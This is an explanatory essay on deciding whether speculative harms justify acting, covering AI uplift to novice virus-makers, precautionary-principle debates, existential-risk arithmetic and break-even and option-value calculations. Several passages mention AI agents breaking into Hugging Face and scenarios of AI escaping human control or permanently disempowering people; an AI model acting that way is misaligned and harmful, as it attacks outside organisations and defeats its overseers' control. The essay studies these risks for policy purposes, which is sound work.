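In these answers, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points for every five-point increase in novices' success rate between 5% and 25%. Continuing at that rate would give a risk of 1.2% when half of novices succeed, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. It is as if they had tied about a third of the original 0.3% to what novices can do with AI, and the rest to dangers that such help wouldn't change, such as accidents in professional laboratories. That explains why a fivefold increase in novice success only slightly more than doubles the risk.

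The forecasters didn't expect an uplift of that size soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This looks a little low given what Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts. On the generous assumptions above, removing bad advice on a single task could alone have brought the 2025 group to around 11%, and the 2026 models appear to no longer give much of it. The forecasters may have overcorrected after overestimating AI the first time.

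### How far a benchmark should move the estimate

The forecasters' pattern lets us convert different amounts of uplift into outbreak risk. The table starts from a 5% success rate for novices and an outbreak risk of 0.3%.

| AI multiplies novices' success by | Where the multiple comes from | Novices who succeed | Outbreak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | Trial, typical task | 7% | 0.34% |
| 2.62 | Trial, top of the interval | 13% | 0.46% |
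| 4.16 | Computer-based study | 21% | 0.62% |

Taking the computer-based study at face value would double the estimated risk, while relying on the laboratory trial would raise it by about an eighth. The trial should carry more weight because it measured physical work, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones have corrected some of the mistakes that held people back. An increase of between one-eighth and one-half seems reasonable given the current benchmark evidence, with the upper part of that range more plausible for today's models than for those of 2025. This estimate covers only help to beginners. Better help to trained people could increase the risk further, but there is no comparable trial to show by how much.

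These adjustments are small compared with the disagreement about the starting estimate. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Better data on AI scores would do little to reduce this disagreement, because much of the risk depends on intent, release and accidents, which no benchmark measures.

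Low scores on biology benchmarks were more informative than high scores are now. Righetti notes that when models answered questions less well than experts, companies could use those results to help rule out serious danger. A model that can't explain a procedure is unlikely to guide somebody through it. Once models passed the experts, that reassurance was gone, but their high scores are not equally strong evidence of danger, because an attack requires more than knowing the answers. Further gains on the same tests therefore add little evidence.

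Laboratory trials could add more evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark, and occupied four people full-time for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker benchmark tests of each new model. If a quarter of the AI group finished in a repeat trial while the internet group stayed near 5%, that would be a much stronger reason for alarm than any further rise in the virology benchmark score.

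## Deciding whether a speculative harm is a reason to act

Policymakers must decide how to respond to harms such as a catastrophic outbreak while forecasters still disagree widely about how likely one is. Philosophers worked through much of this problem in the 2000s, in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the molecular scale.

### When "if" becomes "then"

Some nanotechnology enthusiasts promised indefinite life, machines that read minds, and goods assembled molecule by molecule, and ethicists began to debate who should have access to them. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to a pattern he saw in these debates. A writer starts with a harmless conditional, such as "if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder". By the end, the writer has dropped the "if" without showing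 that the treatment is any more likely, and treats anyone who doubts the research as complicit in people's deaths.

Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce and that people were wasting it. While ethicists discussed mind-reading machines, doctors were already implanting electrodes that altered patients' movements and moods.

Extrapolating from trends was one way that people came to treat a hypothetical technology as an expected one. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words on a screen. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later, and the minutes suggest that at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That date doesn't follow from the numbers. Linguists put speech at about 39 bits a second, or 2,340 a minute. If the rate had kept rising twentyfold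 every four years, it would have reached that speed in about 2011, while adding 38 bits a minute every four years would have given only about 170 by 2020.

In 2023, two Californian teams reported devices that decoded attempts to speak at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to half the speed of conversation. The hope wasn't absurd, though 2020 was too early. The devices' reliance on attempted speech fits Nordmann's warning that controlling a machine is different from transmitting a thought.

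Nordmann accepted global warming as a trend that justified action, because people had checked that it was real before looking for ways to slow it, and because it needed no scientific breakthrough to continue. His test is whether present conditions give us reason to believe the "if", which is close to asking for evidence on steps 2 and 3 of the argument from a trend.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation was a distraction. Confining ethics to current or likely issues, she argued, would leave new research without guidance. It would also rank problems by likelihood alone, when a bad enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely. Roache wanted people to concentrate on whatever would do the most good, however speculative it was.

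Whether concern is scarce is partly an empirical question, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Public concern therefore doesn't seem to be fixed. Nordmann's point applies more strongly to a regulator's staff and budget, which are much closer to fixed.

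Later writers have looked for a middle position. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023) defends speculation as groundwork that can identify research questions and clarify concepts before a technology is imminent. Armin Grunwald also accepts speculation, provided that people are clear about how much is known, but he refuses to call it applied ethics. According to *From Nano to Quantum* (2025), Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip asked for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate.

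Roache is persuasive about what people should think about, since thinking takes few resources and an early start helps. But a scenario can deserve discussion and still be far too weak to justify a law, and Nordmann is persuasive about what should count as a reason for such burdensome steps.

### Arguments from mere possibility

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) stated the dispute more exactly in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. In a mere possibility argument, someone reasons that people should not do A because it can lead to B, which would be terrible, without saying how likely B is.

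Such arguments can be good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, yet he should obviously put it down.

Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could provoke a conflict that eventually leads to war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which arguments deserve attention.

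An argument that A could cause harm fails the test of alternative effects if A could just as plausibly lead to something good that matters at least as much. For example, critics of nanotechnology feared that armies could use insect-sized flying robots for attacks. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and important, they cancel out, and together they give no reason to oppose or support the robots.

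The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Some people opposed nanotechnology because they thought it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Hansson replies that any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people developed instead, so this possibility is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

The bare claim that AI could help somebody make a dangerous virus fails the test of alternative effects, because AI could also help somebody make a vaccine. A defender has to show that the harm is more plausible than the benefit, or larger, or likely to come first. A much better argument would be that a vaccine needs clinical trials and mass production while an attacker needs neither, and people can check those claims.

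### What a trend adds

Hansson designed his tests for cases in which nobody can say which possibility is more plausible. A trend can sometimes provide a reason to favor one, by showing that an obstacle on a known route to the harm is shrinking. If somebody also knows roughly where the threshold lies, the trend can give a range of dates for reaching it. The scenario is then more than a mere possibility because it has a mechanism and a timetable, though both could turn out to be wrong.

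A trend can't supply the route, however. The table compares four feared harms.

| Feared harm | Is there a known route? | Is there a trend along that route? | Can anyone date it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanomachines replace humanity | No | No | No |
| A beginner makes a dangerous virus with AI's help | In outline | For knowledge, but not yet for laboratory skill | Only very roughly |
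| AI agents break into outside organisations | Yes | Yes, in hacking scores | It happened in July 2026 |
| AI systems permanently disempower people | Several suggestions, none established | For general ability, but not for conduct | Not without a threshold |

The bottom row is the difficult one. Most versions of the scenario require AI systems that can carry out long plans, and rising time horizons make that ability more plausible. But they don't make the scenario's premise about how those systems would behave any more or less plausible.

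### The precautionary principle

Gee reports in *More or less precaution?* that the precautionary principle, a rule for such cases, now appears in many laws and constitutions, including France's. Some versions are much stronger than others.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. Strong versions require precautions. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, calls for them whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The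 strongest form of the principle bans an activity until somebody shows that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that the nitrites in bacon react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. A strong version of the principle would forbid using nitrites. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, so the principle would also forbid removing them. Sunstein thought people missed this because they notice the danger in front of them and overlook the dangers of the remedy.

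Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He started from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Followed everywhere it is absurd, since nobody would ever board an aeroplane. Gardiner, adapting conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, restricted it to cases in which:

1. decision-makers don't know the probabilities or have good reason to distrust them;
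2. they care little about what they could gain above the worst outcome of the safest option;
3. the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes invented harms. Hansson's pistol example meets all three conditions, because the visitor has no idea of the odds, gains nothing worth having from pulling the trigger, and may die. Flying fails the first two, because the odds are well known and passengers value reaching their destination.

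AI development as a whole fails the second condition because people care a great deal about better medicines and cheaper goods, so Gardiner's rule doesn't support stopping it altogether. The rule could support giving up a particular experiment that offers little benefit and has a realistic, unacceptable worst case.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that every usable version of the principle must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate. This requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also count against it. Among the consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly.

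If the evidence required for a precaution is a scientifically plausible mechanism for serious harm, the same standard supports both banning nitrites in bacon and keeping them. Nitrites can form nitrosamines, which are suspected of causing cancer, but a ban could plausibly cause botulism. In 1978, US regulators instead made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which stops nitrosamines from forming. Within about a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines and still protected against botulism.

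Very weak evidence can often be used to argue both for and against a precaution, so anyone relying on it has to apply it consistently. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify halting AI research, the mere possibility that a halt would prevent a cure for some future plague would be enough to rule out the halt. Requiring evidence of how a harm would come about resolves many of these conflicts, but advocates of a precaution then have to meet that requirement too.

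### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Some advocates accept that a catastrophe is improbable but argue that its size makes up for the low probability. The standard objection is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back and give him a thousand trillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

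Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about why. Some argue that larger promises are less believable. If credibility falls at least as fast as the reward grows, promising more doesn't raise the expected gain. Others would ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. That causes problems when small risks add up. If a million factories each have an independent one in a million chance of exploding, there is a 63% chance that at least one will explode. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended acting on expected value even when probabilities are tiny, arguing that the alternatives have worse implications.

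Most estimates in the present debates are far above this range. The median forecast of 0.3% for a major outbreak in 2028 is roughly the chance that an American home has a reported fire in a given year, and people think it reasonable to insure against that. But the case for a precaution depends on how much it changes the probability of harm, and that change can be much smaller than the probability itself.

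One can test the case for a precaution by asking its advocate whether they would still recommend it if new evidence cut the probability of harm a thousandfold. If they would, because the stakes are so vast, the recommendation doesn't depend on the evidence. An argument from a trend is better in this respect, because it weakens if the trend slows or the next laboratory trial gives worse results than expected.

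### Thorstad on existential risk

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the other half of the calculation, the size of the loss. People who consider preventing human extinction overwhelmingly important usually count the value of an immense future, and they also tend to think the risk of extinction is high. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that a high risk, if it persists, lowers the expected value of that future because humanity is less likely to survive to reach it.

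Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk r is one in six every century, the expected value of the future, V, is only five centuries' worth. Suppose a precaution removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. V then rises by exactly f × v, where v is the value of one century, so even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value. The size of r doesn't affect this gain because a higher risk gives the precaution more to remove but leaves a shorter expected future to protect.

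The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in each later century, eliminating this century's risk adds about 167 centuries to humanity's expected future. Some people expect such a drop because they think safe, advanced AI would protect humanity from later threats. Thorstad finds little evidence for the drop. The case for astronomical stakes therefore depends on a second speculation, about how much risk remains after the dangerous period, which we can't measure from any current trend.

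Advocates can also make their case without counting benefits to the distant future. Eight billion people are alive now, and reducing the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the danger to people alive today is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This is a strong reply to Thorstad's formula, but advocates still have to show that a precaution would reduce the risk by that much.

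Thorstad also objects to the probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI. Thorstad points out that the high estimates are for the risks that are hardest to check. Hostile AI systems don't exist yet, so they can't be counted the way astronomers count asteroids.

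This pattern also has an innocent explanation, since new technologies may really be more dangerous than asteroids, which humanity has survived for a very long time. But that doesn't support an estimate of one in ten over one in a thousand. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are considered, informed opinions, not measurements. Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to treat such numbers as uncertain, but it doesn't show that the true probabilities are negligible.

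### The dispute over AI

Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. David Collingridge described a well-known earlier version of this problem in 1980. He wrote that people can easily change a technology while it is young but don't yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it has become hard to change.

Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future AI abilities, they had to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still shut them down, so the judgement still holds, but by a smaller margin.

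The contributors to that assessment disagree about what should follow from it. Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who were in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have defended quite different policies elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policymakers should prioritise resilience over preventing speculative harms. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations take years to change how they work. That would leave time to respond to problems as they appear. They also think estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic measures such as restricting who may develop powerful models. Such restrictions could backfire by concentrating AI in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone.

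They would rather strengthen defences where harm occurs. An AI model drafting an email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can check incoming messages for signs of fraud. The same reasoning favours checks by DNA sellers, which work whether a person or an AI designed the sequence. Kapoor's signature on the June 2026 letter is therefore consistent with his scepticism about forecasts of catastrophe.

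The weak point is the assumption that adoption will take time. Seth Lazar replies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that AI companies or their backers already supply the software most sectors use, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. Slow adoption by employers also gives little protection against misuse or accidents during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, could attack Hugging Face without any industry having to reorganise itself first.

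Lazar proposes that people consider only plausible extensions of today's AI systems, working within roughly today's institutions. He also suggests asking which features of those systems would make harm more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. This approach might address much of Nordmann's complaint. It covers an AI agent that can use a computer as well as a competent person, but probably not a superintelligence in an unrecognisable society, so it gives little support to the most extreme scenarios.

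In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should use evidence, but argue that demanding a great deal of it before acting favours inaction. Tobacco companies used such demands to delay regulation for decades. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and decide what to release, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment illustrate. Familiar harms are also easier to document than unprecedented ones, so a high standard of proof excludes unprecedented harms regardless of how serious they are.

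They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents, allowing independent tests and protecting whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, also calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. A modest case is enough to justify these measures, because they impose little burden compared with a ban and are useful whichever side is right. Somebody still has to make the harder decision, in advance, about what result would justify a restriction.

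### How often precautions are false alarms

If most precautions against unproven harms proved unnecessary, that would be a reason to demand more evidence before taking another. Hansen and Tickner investigated whether this was so in their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They then compared each case with scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

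A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk from an activity and scientists had since become highly confident (at least 67% sure) that the activity didn't pose that risk. Only four cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
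| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Cancer warnings on saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did little damage that year. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

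The review shows that the critics' own examples were poor, but it can't show how often precautions are unnecessary. Most of its 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics, so they are not a representative sample of precautions. Critics look for false alarms, which should raise the share of false alarms among the cases. But the list would miss any unnecessary rule that nobody complained about, and once regulators have banned a product, few people may bother to prove that it was safe.

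The result also depends heavily on how the cases are categorised. If half of the 32 undecided cases proved to be harmless activities that regulators had restricted, false alarms would rise from four to 20, or almost a quarter of the total. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". The 28 risks classed as real include monosodium glutamate, which US regulators classify as generally safe to eat.

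A study of regulators can reasonably leave out alarms that led to no regulation, but it then misses some of the damage that alarms cause. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine over the claim that it caused autism, yet vaccination rates in Britain fell because the claim frightened parents.

Precautions that work can look unnecessary afterwards. Lazar suggests that algorithmic discrimination has done less damage than researchers feared partly because their warnings led developers to correct the systems. Someone who saw only the outcome might count those warnings as false alarms. Most of the 88 cases concern products or pollution that people had already encountered, so they are a weak guide to harms from capabilities that don't exist yet.

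### Swine flu in 1976

Of the four false alarms, the one that led to the swine flu vaccination was the closest to a warning based on a trend, although it relied on the timing of past epidemics and not on a steadily rising measure. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

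In 1976, scientists had two theories about when flu epidemics came. One was that they came every 11 years, but this rested on only two intervals, between the American epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. The other was that the deadliest strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Neither fitted very well with officials' fear of an epidemic that winter, since the first theory predicted one in 1979 and the second, counting from 1918, predicted one no earlier than 1978. Scientists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, which was probably the better reason for alarm.

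President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. In one of them, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. It had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Swine flu didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

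Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight. The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, so a fairly small chance of a repeat could have justified the expense. They criticize officials for barely considering the alternatives. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. That would have kept most of the protection without injecting anyone unnecessarily.

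David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, and a few colleagues talked about this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since the programme took about 11 weeks to reach 40 million people and at that pace would have needed about a year to reach all 200 million.

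## Comparing acting now with waiting

Anyone can write down a comparison of acting now with waiting, then repeat it with different numbers, though such a calculation might not have changed Sencer's mind about storing the swine flu vaccine.

### The break-even probability

Nieman Watchdog, a journalism website, gives the usual formula for the benefit of a security measure: the probability of a successful attack, times the losses from it, times the reduction in risk. People rarely agree on the probability, but they can work out how high it would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself. This is the break-even probability:

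break-even probability = C / (eL)

A precaution is worth its cost if the yearly probability of the harm is greater than C/(eL), where C is the precaution's yearly cost, L is the loss if the harm happens, and e is the share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents. For example, if a precaution costs $100 million a year and prevents a fifth of the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster, eL is $200 billion and the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000 a year, or 0.05%.

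The forecasters' final median of 0.2% for a major outbreak in 2028 is four times the break-even probability. But the lowest quarter of their earlier estimates were 0.005% or less, at most a tenth of the break-even probability, and if those estimates are right, the precaution isn't worth its cost. For this comparison to apply to a precaution aimed only at attacks, the precaution would have to prevent a fifth of the total risk, including the risk from accidents.

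Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied a version of this test to American security spending after the September 2001 attacks. They calculated that the added spending would pay for itself only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would each have done $100 million of damage, and they concluded that it was excessive. By the same arithmetic, stopping fewer than two attacks a year would be enough if each would have done $100 billion of damage, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed size of the attacks.

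### Which input matters most

Doubling the cost doubles the break-even probability, and doubling either of the other inputs halves it. The input people know least precisely therefore matters most. The table shows the invented case with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $50 million to $200 million | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
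| Share prevented (e) | 0.5 to 0.02 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Loss (L) | $10 trillion to $100 billion | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 |

The loss has the widest range of the numbers here and is the easiest to inflate. Counting lives provides a rough check. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber, 2014) gives $9 million as the value US agencies then placed on preventing one death, so 100,000 deaths would equal a loss of $900 billion. Anyone who uses a loss of $100 trillion should be able to describe a disaster about a hundred times as bad and explain why it is as likely as the smaller one.

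The share prevented, e, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it can be close to zero. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two goals for DNA screening by 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Neither percentage is the same as e, because somebody planning an attack isn't a typical customer, and the companies that don't screen could matter far more than their market share suggests. Still, realistic tests give some evidence about e, while hardly anything can narrow the range for L.

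### The precaution's own harms

The cost of a precaution has to include everything people lose because of it. Mueller and Stewart put direct American spending on extra security from 2001 to 2011 at $690 billion, and other costs at $417 billion. Those other costs included $100 billion for passengers' time in airport queues and $32 billion for road deaths among people who drove short distances to avoid the airport. Counting only the direct spending would miss more than a third of the total.

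Delays to medicine can be worse. Suppose the invented precaution also delays one new medicine each year by a month, and each medicine would save 1,000 lives a year. The delays would cause about 83 additional deaths a year. Valuing each life at $9 million adds $750 million to the yearly cost and raises the break-even probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 235, or 0.43%. That is above the forecasters' median, so the precaution would no longer be worth its cost. Monrad and colleagues therefore have good reason to include among their goals keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

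Even the prospect of a rule can do harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. A precaution that slows vaccine research may also make the next outbreak worse, and that harm has to be subtracted from e.

### Counting back from the threshold

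The break-even test can show that a precaution is worth having without showing when to begin. For that, one subtracts the lead time from the date of the threshold:

latest safe start = expected date of threshold − lead time

If a harm becomes feasible when the AI time horizon reaches eight times its present length, it is three doublings away. That would take 393 days at METR's doubling time of 131 days, or 588 days at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days.

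A realistic lead time is about 340 days, roughly the gap between the publication of the new US DNA screening policy and the date it takes full effect. That leaves 53 days to decide at the faster rate and 248 at the slower one. The table also includes the ends of METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure (107 and 161 days) and the 3.6-month pace METR reported in November.

| Doubling time | Days until threshold | Days left to decide |
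|---|---|---|
| 107 days | 321 | 19 too late |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 329 | 11 too late |
| 131 days | 393 | 53 |
| 161 days | 483 | 143 |
| 196 days | 588 | 248 |

Governments are also slow to start. The White House issued the screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's own executive order, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Counted from that deadline, the lead time is nearly 800 days, which is too long for every row of the table. The dates also depend on the threshold. If the harm became feasible at four times the present level instead of eight, every date would be one doubling earlier, and at 131 days per doubling the latest safe start would have passed 78 days ago.

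### How early to plan

A planner who uses the middle of the range will be late about half the time. How much earlier to aim depends on what lateness costs. Being ready one day earlier costs a day's share of C for certain. It brings a benefit, a day's share of eLp, only if the threshold has already been crossed, where p is the yearly probability of the harm from then on. The extra day is therefore worth paying for whenever the chance that the threshold has been crossed is greater than C/(eLp). This gives a simple rule:

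acceptable chance of being late = break-even probability / p

In the invented case, if the harm has a 0.1% chance of happening each year after the threshold, the acceptable chance of being late is one in two, and planning for the middle of the range is fine. The acceptable chance falls to one in six if the yearly chance of harm is 0.3%, and to one in twenty if it is 1%.

Suppose the threshold is most likely to arrive in 393 days, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 100 days. Someone who accepts a one in two chance of being late has 53 days left to decide. Someone who accepts a one in six chance should have begun 44 days ago, and someone who accepts a one in twenty chance should have begun 111 days ago. So two people with the same AI forecast can reasonably disagree about whether to act today if they disagree about how dangerous the world will be after the threshold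 is reached.

The rule treats each day of delay as equally harmful. That is too lenient when the first day of delay does permanent damage, as when a developer releases an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be better than acting now, even when acting now would do more good than harm. Economists call the gain from waiting option value, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry introduced it independently the same year.

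Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $4 billion of expected loss if a certain harm is feasible, which is 30% likely. If the harm isn't feasible, the precaution achieves nothing. A laboratory trial will show in a year whether the harm is feasible, but waiting that year would reduce the benefit by $400 million.

| Course | Net gain if feasible (30%) | Net gain if not (70%) | Expected gain |
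|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now, with no refund | $3 billion | −$1 billion | $200 million |
| Wait for the trial | $2.6 billion | 0 | $780 million |
| Begin now, stop if the trial is negative | $3 billion | −$100 million | $830 million |

Buying now is better than never buying, but waiting is better still, because it avoids wasting $1 billion in the 70% of cases where the harm isn't feasible. The third course is slightly better than waiting, assuming that only $100 million of the cost falls in the first year and that people can cancel the rest.

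A precaution's irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait. A ban can scatter a research team that took ten years to assemble, and repealing the ban won't bring it back. Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. In this example, buying now becomes better than waiting if the year's delay would forfeit more than about $2.3 billion of the $4 billion. Textbook exercises in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) show the same trade-off for the climate. Waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden, irreversible change favour acting early.

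Waiting also fails if the precaution takes a long time to put in place. With a lead time of 340 days, someone who waits a year for a trial before starting will have no safeguard for almost two years. Drafting the rules and testing the equipment during the trial can save much of that time without committing anyone to using them.

### Evidence that arrives only with the harm

Delay has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time regardless of what anyone decided. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about AI, and add that some industries may be unable to give the technology up if it proves harmful. They conclude that society should adopt AI gradually, and speed up only when fairly sure that no disaster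 is coming.

They also conclude that if the possible damage from a technology is large and grows with its power, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. Faster improvement raises the possible damage along with the benefits. It also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the benefits, because more of them lie in the future.

Gans changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite advice. If harms come to light only through use, nobody learns about them by waiting. In Gans's two-period model, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of damage is below 20%. If one period of full use would reveal the damage and people could then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability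 of about 32%. If people can't stop, full adoption loses this advantage, though Gans finds that a limited start can still be worthwhile.

Both models fit part of the evidence. Active Site learned about biological misuse from a harmless stand-in, so waiting for another trial could provide a good deal of information without anyone being hurt. Much of what people know about how AI agents behave came from real break-ins, which is closer to Gans's assumption. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the laboratories best placed to discover a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

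Limited trials let decision-makers learn without full exposure to the risks. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or needs testing in a restricted setting, called a sandbox, and then use the test results to release or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly advises companies adopting AI to run a cheap pilot before committing large sums. Regulators can also test precautions this way, for example by trying a screening rule with a few sellers before imposing it on all of them. But a pilot keeps the later choice open only if someone is prepared to cancel the project afterwards.

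### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little to control a technology well early on and have too little power to control it later. This is also an objection to waiting. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control gets harder partly because people and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who have come to depend on it resist attempts to control it.

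The new US policy, for example, requires benchtop DNA synthesis machines to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. Manufacturers can build this into new machines fairly easily, but adding it to machines already in laboratories would presumably be harder. Every year of waiting would add to the number of machines without this safeguard.

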